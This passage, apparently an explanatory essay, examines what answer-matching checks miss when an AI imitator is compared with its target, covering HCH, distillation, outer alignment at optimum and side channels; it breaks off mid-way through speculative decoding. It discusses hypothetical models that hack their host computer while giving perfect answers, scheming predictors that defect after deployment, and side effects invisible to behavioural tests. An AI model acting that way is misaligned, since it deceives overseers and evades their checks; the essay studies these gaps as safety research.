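# What matching answers leaves out when an imitator is compared with the system it imitates

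## What is the query boundary, and who relies on it?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to copy another's behaviour from examples. It interests AI safety researchers because a machine that reproduces the judgement of someone people already trust looks safer than one that pursues a goal of its own. The usual check is to ask the machine and the person the same questions and count how often their answers agree.

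Suppose a hospital trains a language model to answer questions about medicines as its most careful pharmacist would. The director puts ten thousand questions to both, finds no difference in their answers, and concludes that the model is as safe as the pharmacist. This conclusion assumes that the two would also agree on questions the director didn't ask, which can be doubted. But even if they would agree on every possible question, the director has compared only their answers. The pharmacist takes four minutes to answer a question, while the model takes one second. The model runs on a server with a network connection, and the hospital can run nine hundred copies of it at once, but there is only one pharmacist. These differences don't appear in the answers, so it takes further argument to show that they are harmless.

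Some terms will help. The *target* is the system being imitated, here the pharmacist, and the *imitator* is the system trained to give the target's answers. A *query* is one question put to a system, with everything it is given to read, so the patient's records and any earlier conversation are part of the query. Write X for the set of possible queries, A for the set of possible answers, and M(a | x) for the probability that M gives answer a to query x. An imitator M and a target T are *query-equivalent* when

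M(a | x) = T(a | x) for every x in X and every a in A.

If both systems are deterministic, this reduces to M(x) = T(x) for every input x. The *query boundary* limits the comparison to the inputs a system receives and the answers it returns.

Query equivalence is too demanding for anyone to verify by testing, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 possible strings of a hundred words. It is still worth assuming in full, because that separates doubts about whether the answers match from doubts about what matching answers would prove.

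### HCH and distillation

A copy of one pharmacist can answer only what one pharmacist can work out, so more ambitious proposals choose a larger target. The best known is Paul Christiano's HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a human answers a question with the help of a machine that answers exactly as she would if she had access to the same machine. Expanding this recursive definition gives what Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes as a massive tree of humans who consult each other.

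Suppose a two-level version of HCH is asked whether a patient who takes drugs A and B can start drug C. The pharmacist at the top passes on two subquestions, whether C interacts with A and whether C interacts with B, and a copy of her answers each one. The first copy reports no interaction. The second reports that C raises the level of B in the blood, so the patient should take half as much B. The pharmacist combines these answers and replies that the patient can start C with half the dose of B. This takes three people's worth of thought. If everyone above the bottom level asks two subquestions, a twenty-level tree takes 1,048,575 people, and HCH proper has no bottom level.

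Nobody can run such a tree, so the proposal is to train a model to give the answers it would give. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call their procedure for this Iterated Amplification. It starts with a model X that answers at random. The human expert H may put subquestions to copies of X, but at first the replies are useless, so she is in effect working alone, and X learns to copy her simpler answers. Once it can do that, its replies begin to help. In the example, the pharmacist can now give "does C interact with B?" to the model instead of to a copy of herself, and she and two copies of the model together do the work of the two-level tree. X then learns to give that group's answers directly, in one run, without the pharmacist or subquestions. This last step is *distillation*, which means training a model to reproduce the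 answers of a slower or larger system. If everything goes well, each repetition of the cycle adds a level to the tree.

In the implementation of Christiano and colleagues, the model X learns only from pairs (Q, A), each a question and the composite's final answer. The training program also stores full transcripts, (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Q_k, A_k, A), which include every subquestion and subanswer, but it uses them to train a separate model that stands in for the human. Christiano and colleagues describe the decomposition as "discarded as an artifact of training" and expect that X will generally reach its answers by some other procedure.

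They count this as an advantage, since breaking a problem into independent pieces is often much less efficient than treating it whole. Their experiments fit that view. They used five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph of 64 vertices, with a hand-coded algorithm in place of the human. X learned all five with at worst a modest slowdown compared with training on the correct answers. Running the decompositions directly as a recursive program would have been inefficient for every one of them. So the method is attractive partly because the imitator does not do what the target does. (The experiments give no evidence on whether people can break up interesting real-world questions in this way, as the paper points out.)

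Hubinger puts the same idea more compactly. Let Amp(M) be the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. *Imitative amplification* repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). The process reaches its fixed point, HCH, when M and Amp(M) give the same answers. He adds in a footnote that this holds only in the limit of infinite data, model size and training time.

### What an imitation loss measures

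Training needs a number that says how far the imitator still is from the target. This number is the *loss*, and training adjusts the model to make it smaller. A standard imitation loss is

L(M) = E[ −log M(a | x) ],

where the average runs over queries x from some training distribution and over answers a that the target gives to them. The imitator pays a large penalty when it assigned a low probability to what the target in fact said. Say the pharmacist would answer a certain borderline query "yes" nine times in ten. An imitator that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of about 0.325 on that query, which is as low as it can get, because the remainder comes from the pharmacist's own variability. An imitator that gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.693. The difference of 0.368 is the *KL divergence* between the two sets of probabilities, a standard measure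 of how far one distribution lies from another.

This formula depends on M only through the probability M gives to each answer. It has no term for how long M ran, how much memory or electricity it used, what it wrote to disk before it answered, or how many other copies were running. Replacing M with a different system that has the same answer probabilities leaves the loss exactly the same. More training cannot help, because once the answers match there is no error left to reduce.

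Other parts of a training procedure can bear on these things. Engineers fix the size of the network and the computing budget, and they can inspect the result. Hubinger's version supplements the imitation loss with a human overseer, assisted by an earlier version of the model. The overseer searches the new model for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour using transparency tools, which are methods for reading what goes on inside a network. That check deliberately crosses the query boundary. Still, several well-known claims about what imitation would achieve if it succeeded are claims about matching answers.

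### Claims that rest on the boundary

One of the most generous of them comes from a critic. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a long critique of Christiano's programme, and Christiano replied point by point. Yudkowsky grants, for the sake of argument, that someone could build an exact imitation of a human. The imitation would then have exactly the human's alignment properties, meaning it would be as well-intentioned as the human. He thinks this is a real advantage over training a system to win the human's approval, since such a system may find ways of winning approval that the human never meant to reward.

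He denies that exact imitation is available. A person is far cleverer than a pocket calculator but still cannot imitate one without pencil and paper, because the imitation requires all of the calculator's abilities in addition to the person's own. By the same reasoning, a machine that imitates a human exactly must be at least as capable as the human, and probably much more so, which makes it dangerous to have before anyone has aligned it. He also asks how quickly the guarantee weakens when the imitation is inexact. If the imitator is known to be exactly like Christiano but slightly less intelligent, most of the guarantee still holds. If we know only that a human judge cannot tell the imitator from a human, the guarantee covers nothing that a human judge would miss.

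Christiano agrees that perfect imitation would help by ruling out answers with hidden properties that nobody asked for. But he does not find perfect imitation plausible, and he says his approach does not rely on it. He relies on a more capable overseer with insight into the model's reasoning, and on techniques for finding the situations in which the model would behave worst. His imperfect imitators would make plenty of mistakes, but he aims to ensure that being less competent does not make them less well-intentioned.

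The two men disagree about whether exact imitation is attainable, but they largely agree about what would follow from it. "Exact" can mean exact in its answers or in everything it does, and their inference is much safer on the second reading. When Yudkowsky spells out the benefit, he refers to the imitator's outputs and to dangers that would show up in external behaviour unlike a human's. Concluding that the whole system has the human's alignment properties requires the further premise that those properties depend only on the outputs, which neither man argues for.

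Hubinger gave the idea a formal statement in 2020. He lets 𝓜 be the set of all models M: X → A, that is, all functions from inputs to outputs, and treats a loss as a function L: 𝓜 → ℝ that assigns a number to each model. Let l* be the lowest value that L takes anywhere on 𝓜. Then L is *outer aligned at optimum* if

for all M* in 𝓜 such that L(M*) = l*, M* is trying to do what we want.

A loss passes the test when every model with a perfect score has good intentions. The definition is about what a model is trying to do, so honest mistakes do not count against the model.

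Hubinger argues that the optimum matters even though no real training run reaches it. The argument rests on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. A loss that works well for today's models may no longer match what people want as more capable models push it lower. This is less likely if a model with the lowest possible loss is known to be safe.

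He then argues that imitating HCH qualifies because its optimum is known. A perfect imitator gives the same answers as HCH, which consists of humans whom one can choose and instruct. The main alternatives have nothing comparable. If a model learns to maximise a human's approval, the optimum is a tree in which humans alternate with approval-seeking models, and approval is easy to game. If two models learn to debate before a human judge, the optimum is superhuman play at a game of persuasion, and nobody knows what that play looks like.

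The part about HCH can be doubted, since human societies also consist of humans and regularly do things that no sensible member would have chosen. Hubinger thinks carefully instructed humans are more likely to produce an HCH that is not very useful than one that is unsafe, which seems reasonable as a guess but no more than that. The difficulty with the boundary comes instead from the expression M: X → A. It treats a model as a function, which has no running time or hardware, so the definition identifies the model with its answers before the argument begins. A reader soon offered a counterexample that relies on this. Hubinger's later *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* still defines outer alignment by the models that perform optimally, now explicitly "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data".

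Some recent work still relies on matching behaviour. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced imitator of humans would very likely not cause human extinction. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept its extinction, so an imitator that gained such control and accepted extinction would be easy to tell from a human. They call indistinguishability from humans a "fundamentally existentially safe" target.

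Whether a judge can tell an imitator from the original depends on what the judge observes. A judge who observed the whole world would certainly notice an extinction, but an imitation loss compares only answers, so it would not increase if a catastrophe came about by another route. Cohen and Hutter discuss such *side channels*, meaning any route other than the declared answers by which a running computation affects or informs something outside it, and give reasons to think that an imitator would not come to exploit them. Their case therefore does not rest on matching answers alone, although the short version of it reads as though it does.

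Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had earlier proved a similar formal result in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. They want events to unfold much as they would have if the demonstrator (their word for the target) had been acting the whole time. They show that, for the learner they construct, an event that would have been unlikely under the demonstrator has a bounded likelihood under the imitator. This guarantee covers events in the world, not just answers. But in their setting both parties are *policies*, rules for picking actions given past interactions with the environment, so the theorem concerns effects that pass through the chosen actions.

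Commercial developers also compare models by their outputs. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by pursuing a reward, they commonly add a penalty on the KL divergence between the model's outputs and those of a trusted *base policy*. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) reports that all the leading language models of the time used such a penalty, with a purely predictive model as the base. The paper argues that the safeguard becomes unreliable when the base only predicts a trusted policy instead of being one. This problem lies wholly inside the query boundary because it concerns which outputs the penalty permits, and the penalty would still measure only outputs even if the problem were completely fixed.

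### The assumption about the world

People treat a system as a function largely because most of the theory of rational agents does. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters to explain this habit and what is wrong with it.

Alexei is playing a video game. He observes it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. Nothing in the game can reach his brain, and he never has to think about himself. In the idealised version, he can hold the entire game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She has no separate function to feed inputs into, because her choice of action is itself a fact about the world. She is smaller than the world, so she can't store a full model of it. She is also made of the same stuff as everything else, so other things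 can alter her and she can alter herself.

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and agents like Emmy "embedded". By their account, an embedded agent lacks well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of parts similar to those of its environment. These features are related. For instance, a large enough world may contain other copies of the agent, making it unclear where the agent's own outputs end.

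The *Cartesian boundary* is the modelling assumption that agent and world interact only through fixed inputs and outputs. It holds for Alexei and fails for Emmy. Arbital's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, an entry in an online reference work, gives two examples of violations. In one, a person eats a psychedelic mushroom, which changes how she thinks and not merely what she perceives. In the other, an agent drops an anvil on its own head. In both cases the world affects the agent by a route other than its senses. Effects in the opposite direction matter just as much for imitation. For example, a computer warms the room it stands in whatever answer it prints.

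Cohen and Hutter say plainly that the real world has no inputs or outputs, but they insist that an agent's model of the world must have them, because weighing up an action means feeding it into some function and looking at the result. These claims are consistent because inputs and outputs belong to a description that someone has chosen, and a description can be indispensable for planning and still omit things that happen.

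Engineers can also build something like the query boundary into a system. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes today's language-model agents as a learned core joined by a symbolic interface to an engineered runtime, the software around it. The core produces text, and the runtime turns it into tool calls or executes it as code. This split makes the systems more modular and easier to govern, and it gives an evaluator an obvious place to draw the boundary. But the core still runs on a physical machine, and the code still has effects when it runs.

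The query boundary and the Cartesian boundary are thus different sorts of thing. One is a decision about what to compare, and the other is a claim about how a system touches the world. The decision is only as good as the claim, and for real machines the claim is at best approximately true. What a comparison of answers leaves out falls under four headings:

- Time and compute: how long a system takes to answer, and what resources it uses up.
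- Side effects of running: what the computation does to its surroundings apart from its answer.
- Action within the containing world: what happens when answers change the world in which the system itself runs.
- Dealings with other copies: what happens when many instances run at once, or meet.

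## Does giving every answer correctly settle everything a system does?

Hubinger's test for a loss is whether every model with the lowest possible loss is trying to do what we want. A reader called Ofer objected that no loss passes, apart from the odd one whose lowest value no model attains. The argument is short:

1. Take any loss L and any model M that attains its lowest value, l*. M could be a perfect imitator of the hospital's pharmacist.
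2. Write a second program, M′. When M′ receives a query, it first hacks the operating system of the computer it runs on. Then it runs M on the same query and returns M's answer.
3. M and M′ therefore give the same answer to every query.
4. L depends only on a model's answers, so L(M′) = L(M) = l*.
5. M′ is not trying to do what we want, yet it has a perfect score, so L fails the test.

In another version of the argument, M′ begins by committing "mind crimes", which roughly means running computations that contain suffering minds, and the rest is the same. The argument applies whatever L rewards, whether that is imitating HCH or selling as many cigarettes as possible.

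Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, and hacking the computer does not reduce the loss, so training would probably not produce M′. This does not defend the definition, because Hubinger wanted a property that a loss has on its own, whatever the training procedure, and so he asked about *all* the optimal models. Ofer's argument shows that optimal answers do not imply good intentions, but it gives no reason to expect a typical optimal model to be harmful.

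Step 2 has a complication. Hubinger's models are functions from X to A, and a mathematical function is just a set of ordered pairs of inputs and outputs. As *Behavior versus structure* explains, two functions are equal if they have the same pairs, no matter how anyone computes them. Quicksort and bubblesort sort a list in different ways, but they are the same function. M and M′ are likewise one function, so Hubinger's set contains a single member where Ofer's argument requires two. Strictly speaking, it makes no sense to ask whether that member hacks computers, because only a program running on a machine can do that.

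This does not rescue the definition. If the models are functions, "trying to do what we want" can describe only their answers and tells us nothing about the machine in the server room. If the models are programs, the counterexample works. When a reader asked about this, Hubinger agreed that the class of all functions is "obviously too large" and said he had chosen it for its generality. The class is also too coarse here. *Behavior versus structure* notes that infinitely many algorithms compute any given computable function, and that a function may have a minimum running time but never a maximum, because a programmer can always add pointless steps. M′ is M with added steps that serve a purpose.

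Ofer later added that the argument may fail if the loss depends on something besides the output, such as a *regularization term*, which penalizes some feature of the model itself, often its size or complexity. Suppose the loss adds 0.001 for every line of code. If M has 1,000 lines and M′ has 1,050, the loss of M′ is 0.05 higher, so M′ is no longer optimal.

The penalty rules out this M′, but only because hacking happened to take extra code. A 900-line program that gave the same answers by breaking into another computer and using its software would beat both M and M′. The penalty also means that dropping a line of code lowers a model's total loss whenever this reduces accuracy by less than 0.001, so the best model may no longer be a perfect imitator. Hubinger's case for imitating HCH was that we know what the optimum looks like, and we know less about it once a regularization term is added.

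### Counting every channel

Another reader asked Hubinger whether the loss was supposed to depend only on input/output behaviour or could use other information about the model. He replied that he would include "all possible input/output channels" when treating the model as a function. He added that if a model exploited a security hole to tamper with its own loss, he would call that a failure of outer alignment, because the ways of hacking a loss are part of the loss's specification.

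To see what this reply achieves, let D be the set of changes that a program can make to its host computer, and let a model be a function from X to A × D. On a query x, the two programs now give

M(x) = (a, no change) and M′(x) = (a, hacked).

These outputs are different, so M and M′ are different functions, and a loss can give them different scores. So Step 3 of Ofer's argument no longer holds. This is an improvement, and the definition is as mathematically elegant as before because it keeps the same form and only the set of outputs is bigger.

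Someone still has to say what the right value of the new output is. For the answers, imitation settles this, because the right answer is whatever the target would say. But HCH is an idealised tree with no computer underneath it, and the pharmacist has no operating system, so neither target shows what the program should do to one. An engineer can write a rule instead, for example that the program may not alter any file outside its own folder. The rule is sensible, but its quality depends on how well the engineer foresaw what could go wrong, and imitation was attractive because nobody would have to foresee it.

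The mind-crime version is harder to deal with. If M′ simulates a suffering mind and then erases it, the harm happens inside the computer. The only effects outside are a little heat and a delay, and neither is what makes it bad. Counting every input and output channel therefore does not resolve this half of the counterexample, unless the computation's internal states also count as outputs. If they do, an imitator can match its target only by going through the same internal states. A distilled model is useful because it reaches the same answers by a route that takes less computation, so it would fail this comparison by design.

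Lukas Finnveden's *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* takes the opposite approach, deliberately leaving out side channels to defend systems that only make predictions. Hubinger had worried that ideal prediction relies on a *universal prior*, which gives some initial probability to every computable explanation of the data. Some of these explanations might contain scheming agents, who predict accurately while it suits them and then use a false prediction to gain power. Finnveden replies that such a predictor must get something wrong to gain anything, so it isn't optimal. A model that answers every scientific question correctly has no "wiggle room", because any change to its answers would make one of them incorrect. The same reasoning applies to imitation, because imitating a person means predicting what she would say and then saying it.

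In the discussion below the post, Finnveden acknowledges that his definition of optimal performance doesn't constrain what a model does through side channels. He prefers to exclude them because otherwise any model with powerful side channels would be classed as misaligned, even if it had no incentive to use them. He also suspects that supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) doesn't normally encourage a network to use side channels in any particular way. He thinks it is useful to be able to discuss an abstract model's incentives separately from its physical setting.

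One commenter objected that if all the channels count, the optimal policy is to take over the world and then feed oneself questions with known answers, which gives zero loss forever. If only the official channel counts, the commenter argued, the system is safe because the analyst has assumed a world in which it has no dangerous action available, and it seems odd to call this alignment. Finnveden answered the first part by redefining an optimal model as one that correctly predicts every word it is asked to predict, rather than one that achieves the lowest total loss over the history of the world. Under this definition, a model gains nothing from getting easier questions. He expects ordinary training to work the same way, so that a model still learns to avoid a wrong answer that slightly raises its loss now but brings ten easy questions later.

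Finnveden's approach seems the more workable of the two, provided somebody deals with the side channels separately. But it changes what a perfect score means. Outer alignment at optimum, as Hubinger originally defined it, was supposed to show that the whole model had good intentions. Finnveden's version shows only that, if the correct answers are themselves harmless, a model can't do harm through its answers without getting one wrong, and M′ satisfies that condition.

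### When equal answers do guarantee equal effects

The remark about wiggle room has an exact version, which shows how much a perfect match of answers can prove. Suppose a system and its surroundings take turns. At step t the world sends a message o_t and the system replies with an answer a_t. The history after t steps is

h_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_t, a_t),

and h_0 is the empty history. The query at each step consists of the history so far plus the new message. Write M(a | h, o) for the probability that M answers a after history h and message o, and T(a | h, o) for the same probability under the target. Write E(o | h) for the probability that the world sends message o after history h. To keep the sums simple, assume that there are finitely many possible messages and answers.

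The result needs four premises:

- Equal answers: M(a | h, o) = T(a | h, o) for every history h, message o and answer a.
- No other way in: the world influences the system's answers only through the messages it sends.
- No other way out: the system influences later messages only through its answers.
- Same world: the rule E is the same whichever system is running.

Let P_M(h_t) be the probability that history h_t occurs when M is running, and P_T(h_t) the probability that it occurs when T is running. The claim is that P_M(h_t) = P_T(h_t) for every E, every t and every history.

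The proof is by induction on t. Before the first step the only possible history is the empty one, which has probability 1 under both systems. Now suppose the claim holds after t steps. To extend a history h by one step, the world must send some message o and the system must give some answer a. So

P_M(h, o, a) = P_M(h) × E(o | h) × M(a | h, o),

P_T(h, o, a) = P_T(h) × E(o | h) × T(a | h, o).

The first factors are equal by the induction hypothesis. The second factors are equal because the world is the same and the system has no other way to influence it. The third factors are equal because the answers match and the world has no other way to influence them. The products are equal, so the claim holds after t + 1 steps. By induction, it holds for every t.

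The result also applies to events outside the transcript. Let W be any event in the world, such as the patient's recovery. If the probability of W given the full history does not depend on which system produced that history, then P(W), the sum of P(h) × P(W | h) over all histories h, is the same for M and T. Under these premises, a query-equivalent imitator can't be more dangerous than its target in any respect, however long it runs and however complicated its surroundings are.

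The converse also holds. If M and T give different answer probabilities after some history that both could reach, then a world that sends the messages from that history in order produces different distributions for the two systems. So within the boundary, matching after every reachable history is both necessary and sufficient.

Here is an example with two steps. A nurse asks whether a patient can start drug C. The target says yes with probability 0.9 and asks for a kidney test with probability 0.1. If the patient starts the drug, there is a 0.2 chance that the next message reports dizziness. The target then says to stop the drug with probability 0.7 and to halve the dose with probability 0.3. If the target asked for a test, the result is poor with probability 0.3. These are all the possible histories:

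| First answer | Next message | Second answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Dizziness | Stop | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.126 |
| Yes | Dizziness | Halve the dose | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 |
| Yes | No dizziness | Continue | 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.720 |
| Test first | Poor result | Do not start | 0.1 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.030 |
| Test first | Normal result | Start | 0.1 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.070 |

An imitator that satisfies the four premises produces the same table, because it supplies the same first and third factors in every row, and the patient supplies the second.

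Now suppose the imitator's server also floods the hospital network with traffic, so that half the reports of dizziness never arrive. The chance that the next message reports dizziness falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the probability of the first row falls from 0.126 to 0.063. Half the patients who should have heard "stop" or "halve the dose" now hear "continue". Yet the imitator still gives the target's answer to every message it receives, and its imitation loss is as low as before. The assumption that the system affects the hospital only through its answers no longer holds.

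In this case the damage shows up in the transcripts, because fewer of them mention dizziness. The director would find it if she ran both systems on real wards and compared all the messages each one received and sent. She would not find it by asking each system a fixed list of questions, because she would then be supplying the messages herself. Other damage would not show up even in transcripts from real wards. If the traffic disabled the heating in another building and nobody mentioned this to either system, the transcripts would match.

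The premise of equal answers is stronger than it looks, because it requires a match after every history and not just on questions put one at a time. Suppose the pharmacist is alert on half her shifts and tired on the other half, and catches a certain obscure interaction only when she is alert. If we ask her once, on a random shift, she catches it with probability 0.5. An imitator that tosses a fair coin for each answer matches her perfectly on single questions. But suppose two nurses ask about the same interaction during one shift. The pharmacist misses it both times with probability 0.5, while the imitator does so with probability 0.25. To match her after every history, the imitator would have to take its first answer into account when it gives the second. (In this example the imitator happens to be the safer of the two, but it is still not a faithful copy.)

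Her tiredness can also break the premise that the world affects her answers only through the messages she receives. If a noisy ward keeps her awake, it has changed her answers without sending her a message. Machines can be isolated more thoroughly. *Side-channels*, a short post on what a computation can learn about its surroundings, argues that engineers can prevent a program from learning about the outside world. They would have to deny it a clock, network access and any source of randomness, and use error-correcting memory. They would also have to choose training inputs that would be just as likely in a universe with quite different physics and different builders. The post adds that neither precaution is likely to be taken by default. It doesn't cover the program's effects on its surroundings, such as warming the room, which can occur even if the program learns nothing about them.

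The remaining premise, that the world is the same, can fail without any technical fault. A nurse who knows a machine wrote the answer may check it against a textbook, whereas she would have trusted the pharmacist. Her next message then depends on which system answered, even if both gave the same answer. The extra checking could make the imitator safer than its target, but if she thinks computers don't make mistakes, she will check less, which could make it more dangerous.

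The result still holds approximately when the answers contain small errors, but the errors accumulate. Suppose that, after every history, the two systems' answers can be made to agree with probability at least 1 − ε by using the same source of randomness for both. Then the probability that their answers ever differ over n steps is at most nε, so an event with probability p under the target has probability at most p + nε under the imitator. With an error of one in a thousand per step, the bound allows an extra probability of 0.2 after 200 steps. After 1,000 steps the bound is at least 1, so it guarantees nothing.

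The theorem of Cohen and colleagues avoids this by making the errors one-sided. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post presenting the work, describes a learner that deliberately underestimates the probability of each available action and uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator for more data. These requests rapidly become rarer. The induction above suggests why underestimating helps. If we replace the equality between the third factors with "less than or equal to", then a history of any length in which the learner never asks for help is at most as likely as it would be under the demonstrator. The full theorem must also cover the times when the learner asks, and estimates that are still wrong. It assumes that the learner initially gives the correct model of the demonstrator positive probability. The post says that the usual problems of embedding do not arise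 because the imitator can simply be bigger than the demonstrator, but this only addresses whether the demonstrator fits inside the imitator.

### What counts as the same program

Computer scientists met this problem long before anyone wanted to imitate a pharmacist, because they often need to say whether two programs are equivalent. Gurevich and Huggins, in *Equivalence Is In The Eye Of The Beholder*, list four reasonable definitions, each stricter than the last:

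1. Whenever the programs receive the same input, they give the same output.
2. They also have the same *time complexity*, which describes how the running time grows with the size of the input.
3. Their outputs match, and so do their exact running times.
4. No observer who watches the programs run can tell them apart.

Query equivalence is the first of these, extended to probabilities. M′ can also meet stricter standards. Suppose M takes n² steps on a query of length n and the hack takes a fixed 10,000 steps. M′ then takes n² + 10,000 steps, which grows at the same rate for long queries, so the two programs have the same time complexity. Their exact running times differ, but we can remove that difference by replacing M with M₀, a version of M that does nothing for 10,000 steps before it starts. M₀ is harmless, has the same perfect score, and takes exactly as long as M′, so an observer can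 tell them apart only by looking at something other than their answers and running times.

Gurevich and Huggins make a similar point with two programs for a *ring buffer*, a queue with N slots that releases items in the order they arrived. One program uses two processes, one to put items in and one to take them out. The other uses N processes, one for each slot. Gurevich and Huggins prove that the two programs proceed in lock step, and they count them as taking precisely the same time, but the programs use memory differently. The two-process program counts the items with ordinary integers, which grow without limit and could eventually exceed the memory of a small computer. The N-process program avoids this problem by using only single bits. However, its processes share 2N memory locations, compared with N + 2 for the other program. With 100 slots, that is 200 locations compared with 102,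 so the N-process program would be more expensive for a customer who pays for each shared location.

Gurevich and Huggins don't recommend any one definition, because they think different purposes call for different ones. They also point out that the strictest definition depends on what the observer may observe. This seems right, and it means that the strictest definition has no fixed place in the ranking. For an observer who reads only the answers, it is no stricter than the weakest definition. If she can also measure running time, it requires exact running times to match. Hubinger's proposal to count all possible channels amounts to choosing an observer who sees everything that enters or leaves the machine. For safety, the observer should at least be able to notice whatever would cause the harm, and we can't learn what that is from a definition of equivalence.

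Requiring the imitator to use the same algorithm as the target would exclude M′, whose algorithm includes a hack, but it isn't a general way to avoid choosing an observer. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no precise equivalence relation captures the intuitive notion of "the same algorithm". They give examples where the intuition is too indefinite to decide whether two algorithms are the same. We can still say that quicksort and bubblesort are different, but certifying faithful imitation would require deciding the unclear cases too. The requirement also doesn't suit distilled models, which are meant to use a different algorithm from the target.

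### Three ways to miss a difference

The director could miss a difference between the model and the pharmacist in three ways. The difference may lie outside the outputs she counts, it may appear only on queries she never tries, or her scoring method may treat two different outputs as the same. People who complain that behavioural tests are shallow often confuse these problems, but they need different remedies.

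Untested queries are the most familiar problem. An imitator could store the pharmacist's answers to the director's ten thousand questions and say "yes" to everything else. It would pass the test perfectly but be useless on new questions. Rare errors are also easy to miss. If the model goes wrong on one query in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 queries misses every error about 90% of the time. Testing can also miss Finnveden's scheming predictors, which do well in training and testing and give their false answer only after deployment. *Behavior versus structure* recommends examining internal structure because it determines how a system will behave on inputs that nobody has tried. But all of these differences concern answers, so they lie within the query boundary and query equivalence rules them out by definition. It also rules out storing the answers, because no table could hold replies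 to 10^400 questions.

The Fermat test for whether n is prime is an example of a scorer that confuses different outputs. It picks a random integer a smaller than n, divides aⁿ by n and checks whether the remainder is a. Every prime passes. Most composite numbers that pass once will fail with another choice of a. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes the exceptions that make the test unreliable, called *Carmichael numbers*, which are composite but pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because it has no repeated prime factor and because subtracting one from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560.

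Suppose we ask both systems for a three-digit prime. The target says 563, which is prime, the imitator says 561, which is not, and the Fermat test passes both. The director has tried the right query and counted the right output. Repeating the test with other values of a will not reveal the error, but dividing 561 by 3 will. The imitation loss from the previous section doesn't have this weakness, because it treats any two different strings as different answers. Most practical evaluations need something looser, since "take half as much B" and "halve the dose of B" should count as agreement. A scorer that checks only the name of the drug is too loose, and the remedy is one that also checks the dose.

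The boundary itself is at fault only when the difference lies outside the counted outputs. M′ gives the same answers as M, word for word, even on queries the director didn't try, so a longer test or a stricter scorer wouldn't help her. Even if she put every possible hundred-word question to both programs and compared the replies letter by letter, she would not learn that one of them had taken over the server.

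## Can two systems give identical answers and differ in time and compute?

The purpose of distillation is to produce a system that gives the same answers as another while using less time and compute. An HCH tree in which each person asks ten subquestions, cut off five levels below the person at the top, contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111 people. If each of them works for an hour, one answer takes 111,111 person-hours, or about 56 years of full-time work for one person. Even if everyone on a level works at the same time, the answer takes about six hours, whereas a distilled imitator might give the same answer in five seconds.

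Nobody would have a reason to train an imitator that took as much time and compute as the HCH tree. So people who call a distilled model a faithful copy of HCH are assuming, usually without saying so, that a copy doesn't have to use the same time and compute. This seems right for a question that someone asks once and checks by hand. But time and compute also affect how often people use a system and whether anyone can keep up with checking its answers.

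### What cheap answers change

The hospital's pharmacist takes four minutes over a question, so she answers 120 in an eight-hour day. The model takes one second, so a single copy can answer 86,400 in 24 hours. Suppose both make a dangerous mistake on one question in 10,000, and on exactly the same questions. The pharmacist then makes one such mistake about every 83 working days, while the model, if it is kept busy, makes eight or nine a day. The imitation loss is an average over queries, so it is the same in both cases. (The model also gives more than 86,000 good answers a day, and some of them go to patients who would otherwise have had no advice at all.)

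The hospital might not have 86,400 questions a day, but people ask more questions when answers are quick and easy to get. A nurse who would never interrupt the pharmacist to ask about a vitamin tablet will ask the model, and the hospital's software can query it automatically about every prescription. These new questions will often be unlike the old ones. A test on questions that people used to ask the pharmacist doesn't cover them, although full query equivalence does.

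Checking is harder to scale up. A second pharmacist who needs two minutes to review each answer can keep up with the first. Reviewing everything the model could produce in a day would take 2,880 hours, or 360 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. The hospital would probably check a sample or have another model do the checking, and either way it would know less about each answer than before. It would also have less time to react, because if it takes two hours to notice a fault and withdraw the system, the pharmacist gives 30 more answers while the model gives up to 7,200.

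The gap between HCH and its imitator is too wide for HCH to be a guide to how people will use the imitator. One server that answers every five seconds gives 17,280 answers a day. The tree would need about 240 million people working eight-hour shifts to match that. Even if Hubinger is right that we know what each answer would be like, nobody has experienced a world where people can consult such a tree thousands of times a day.

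### Speculative decoding

So far the imitator has been faster than its target, but a system's speed can also vary with the text it is producing, even when its answers match the target's exactly. *Speculative decoding*, a common way of speeding up language models, is a good example because its designers proved that the answers match.

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token normally requires a full run, or *pass*, of the model. A single pass can also compute the model's probabilities at several positions in existing text, in about the time it takes to produce one token. Checking a draft is therefore much faster than writing it. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, use a small, fast model to draft a few tokens and a large model to check them all in one pass. They call the large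 model the target, and it is also the target in this report's sense. The imitator is the combined system, not the small model, whose own answers may be quite poor.

Let p(x) be the probability that the large model gives to token x as the next token, and q(x) the probability that the small model gives to it. The combined system chooses a token as follows:

1. Draw a token x from q.
2. If q(x) is no greater than p(x), accept x. Otherwise accept it with probability p(x)/q(x).
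3. If x is rejected, draw a replacement from the distribution proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

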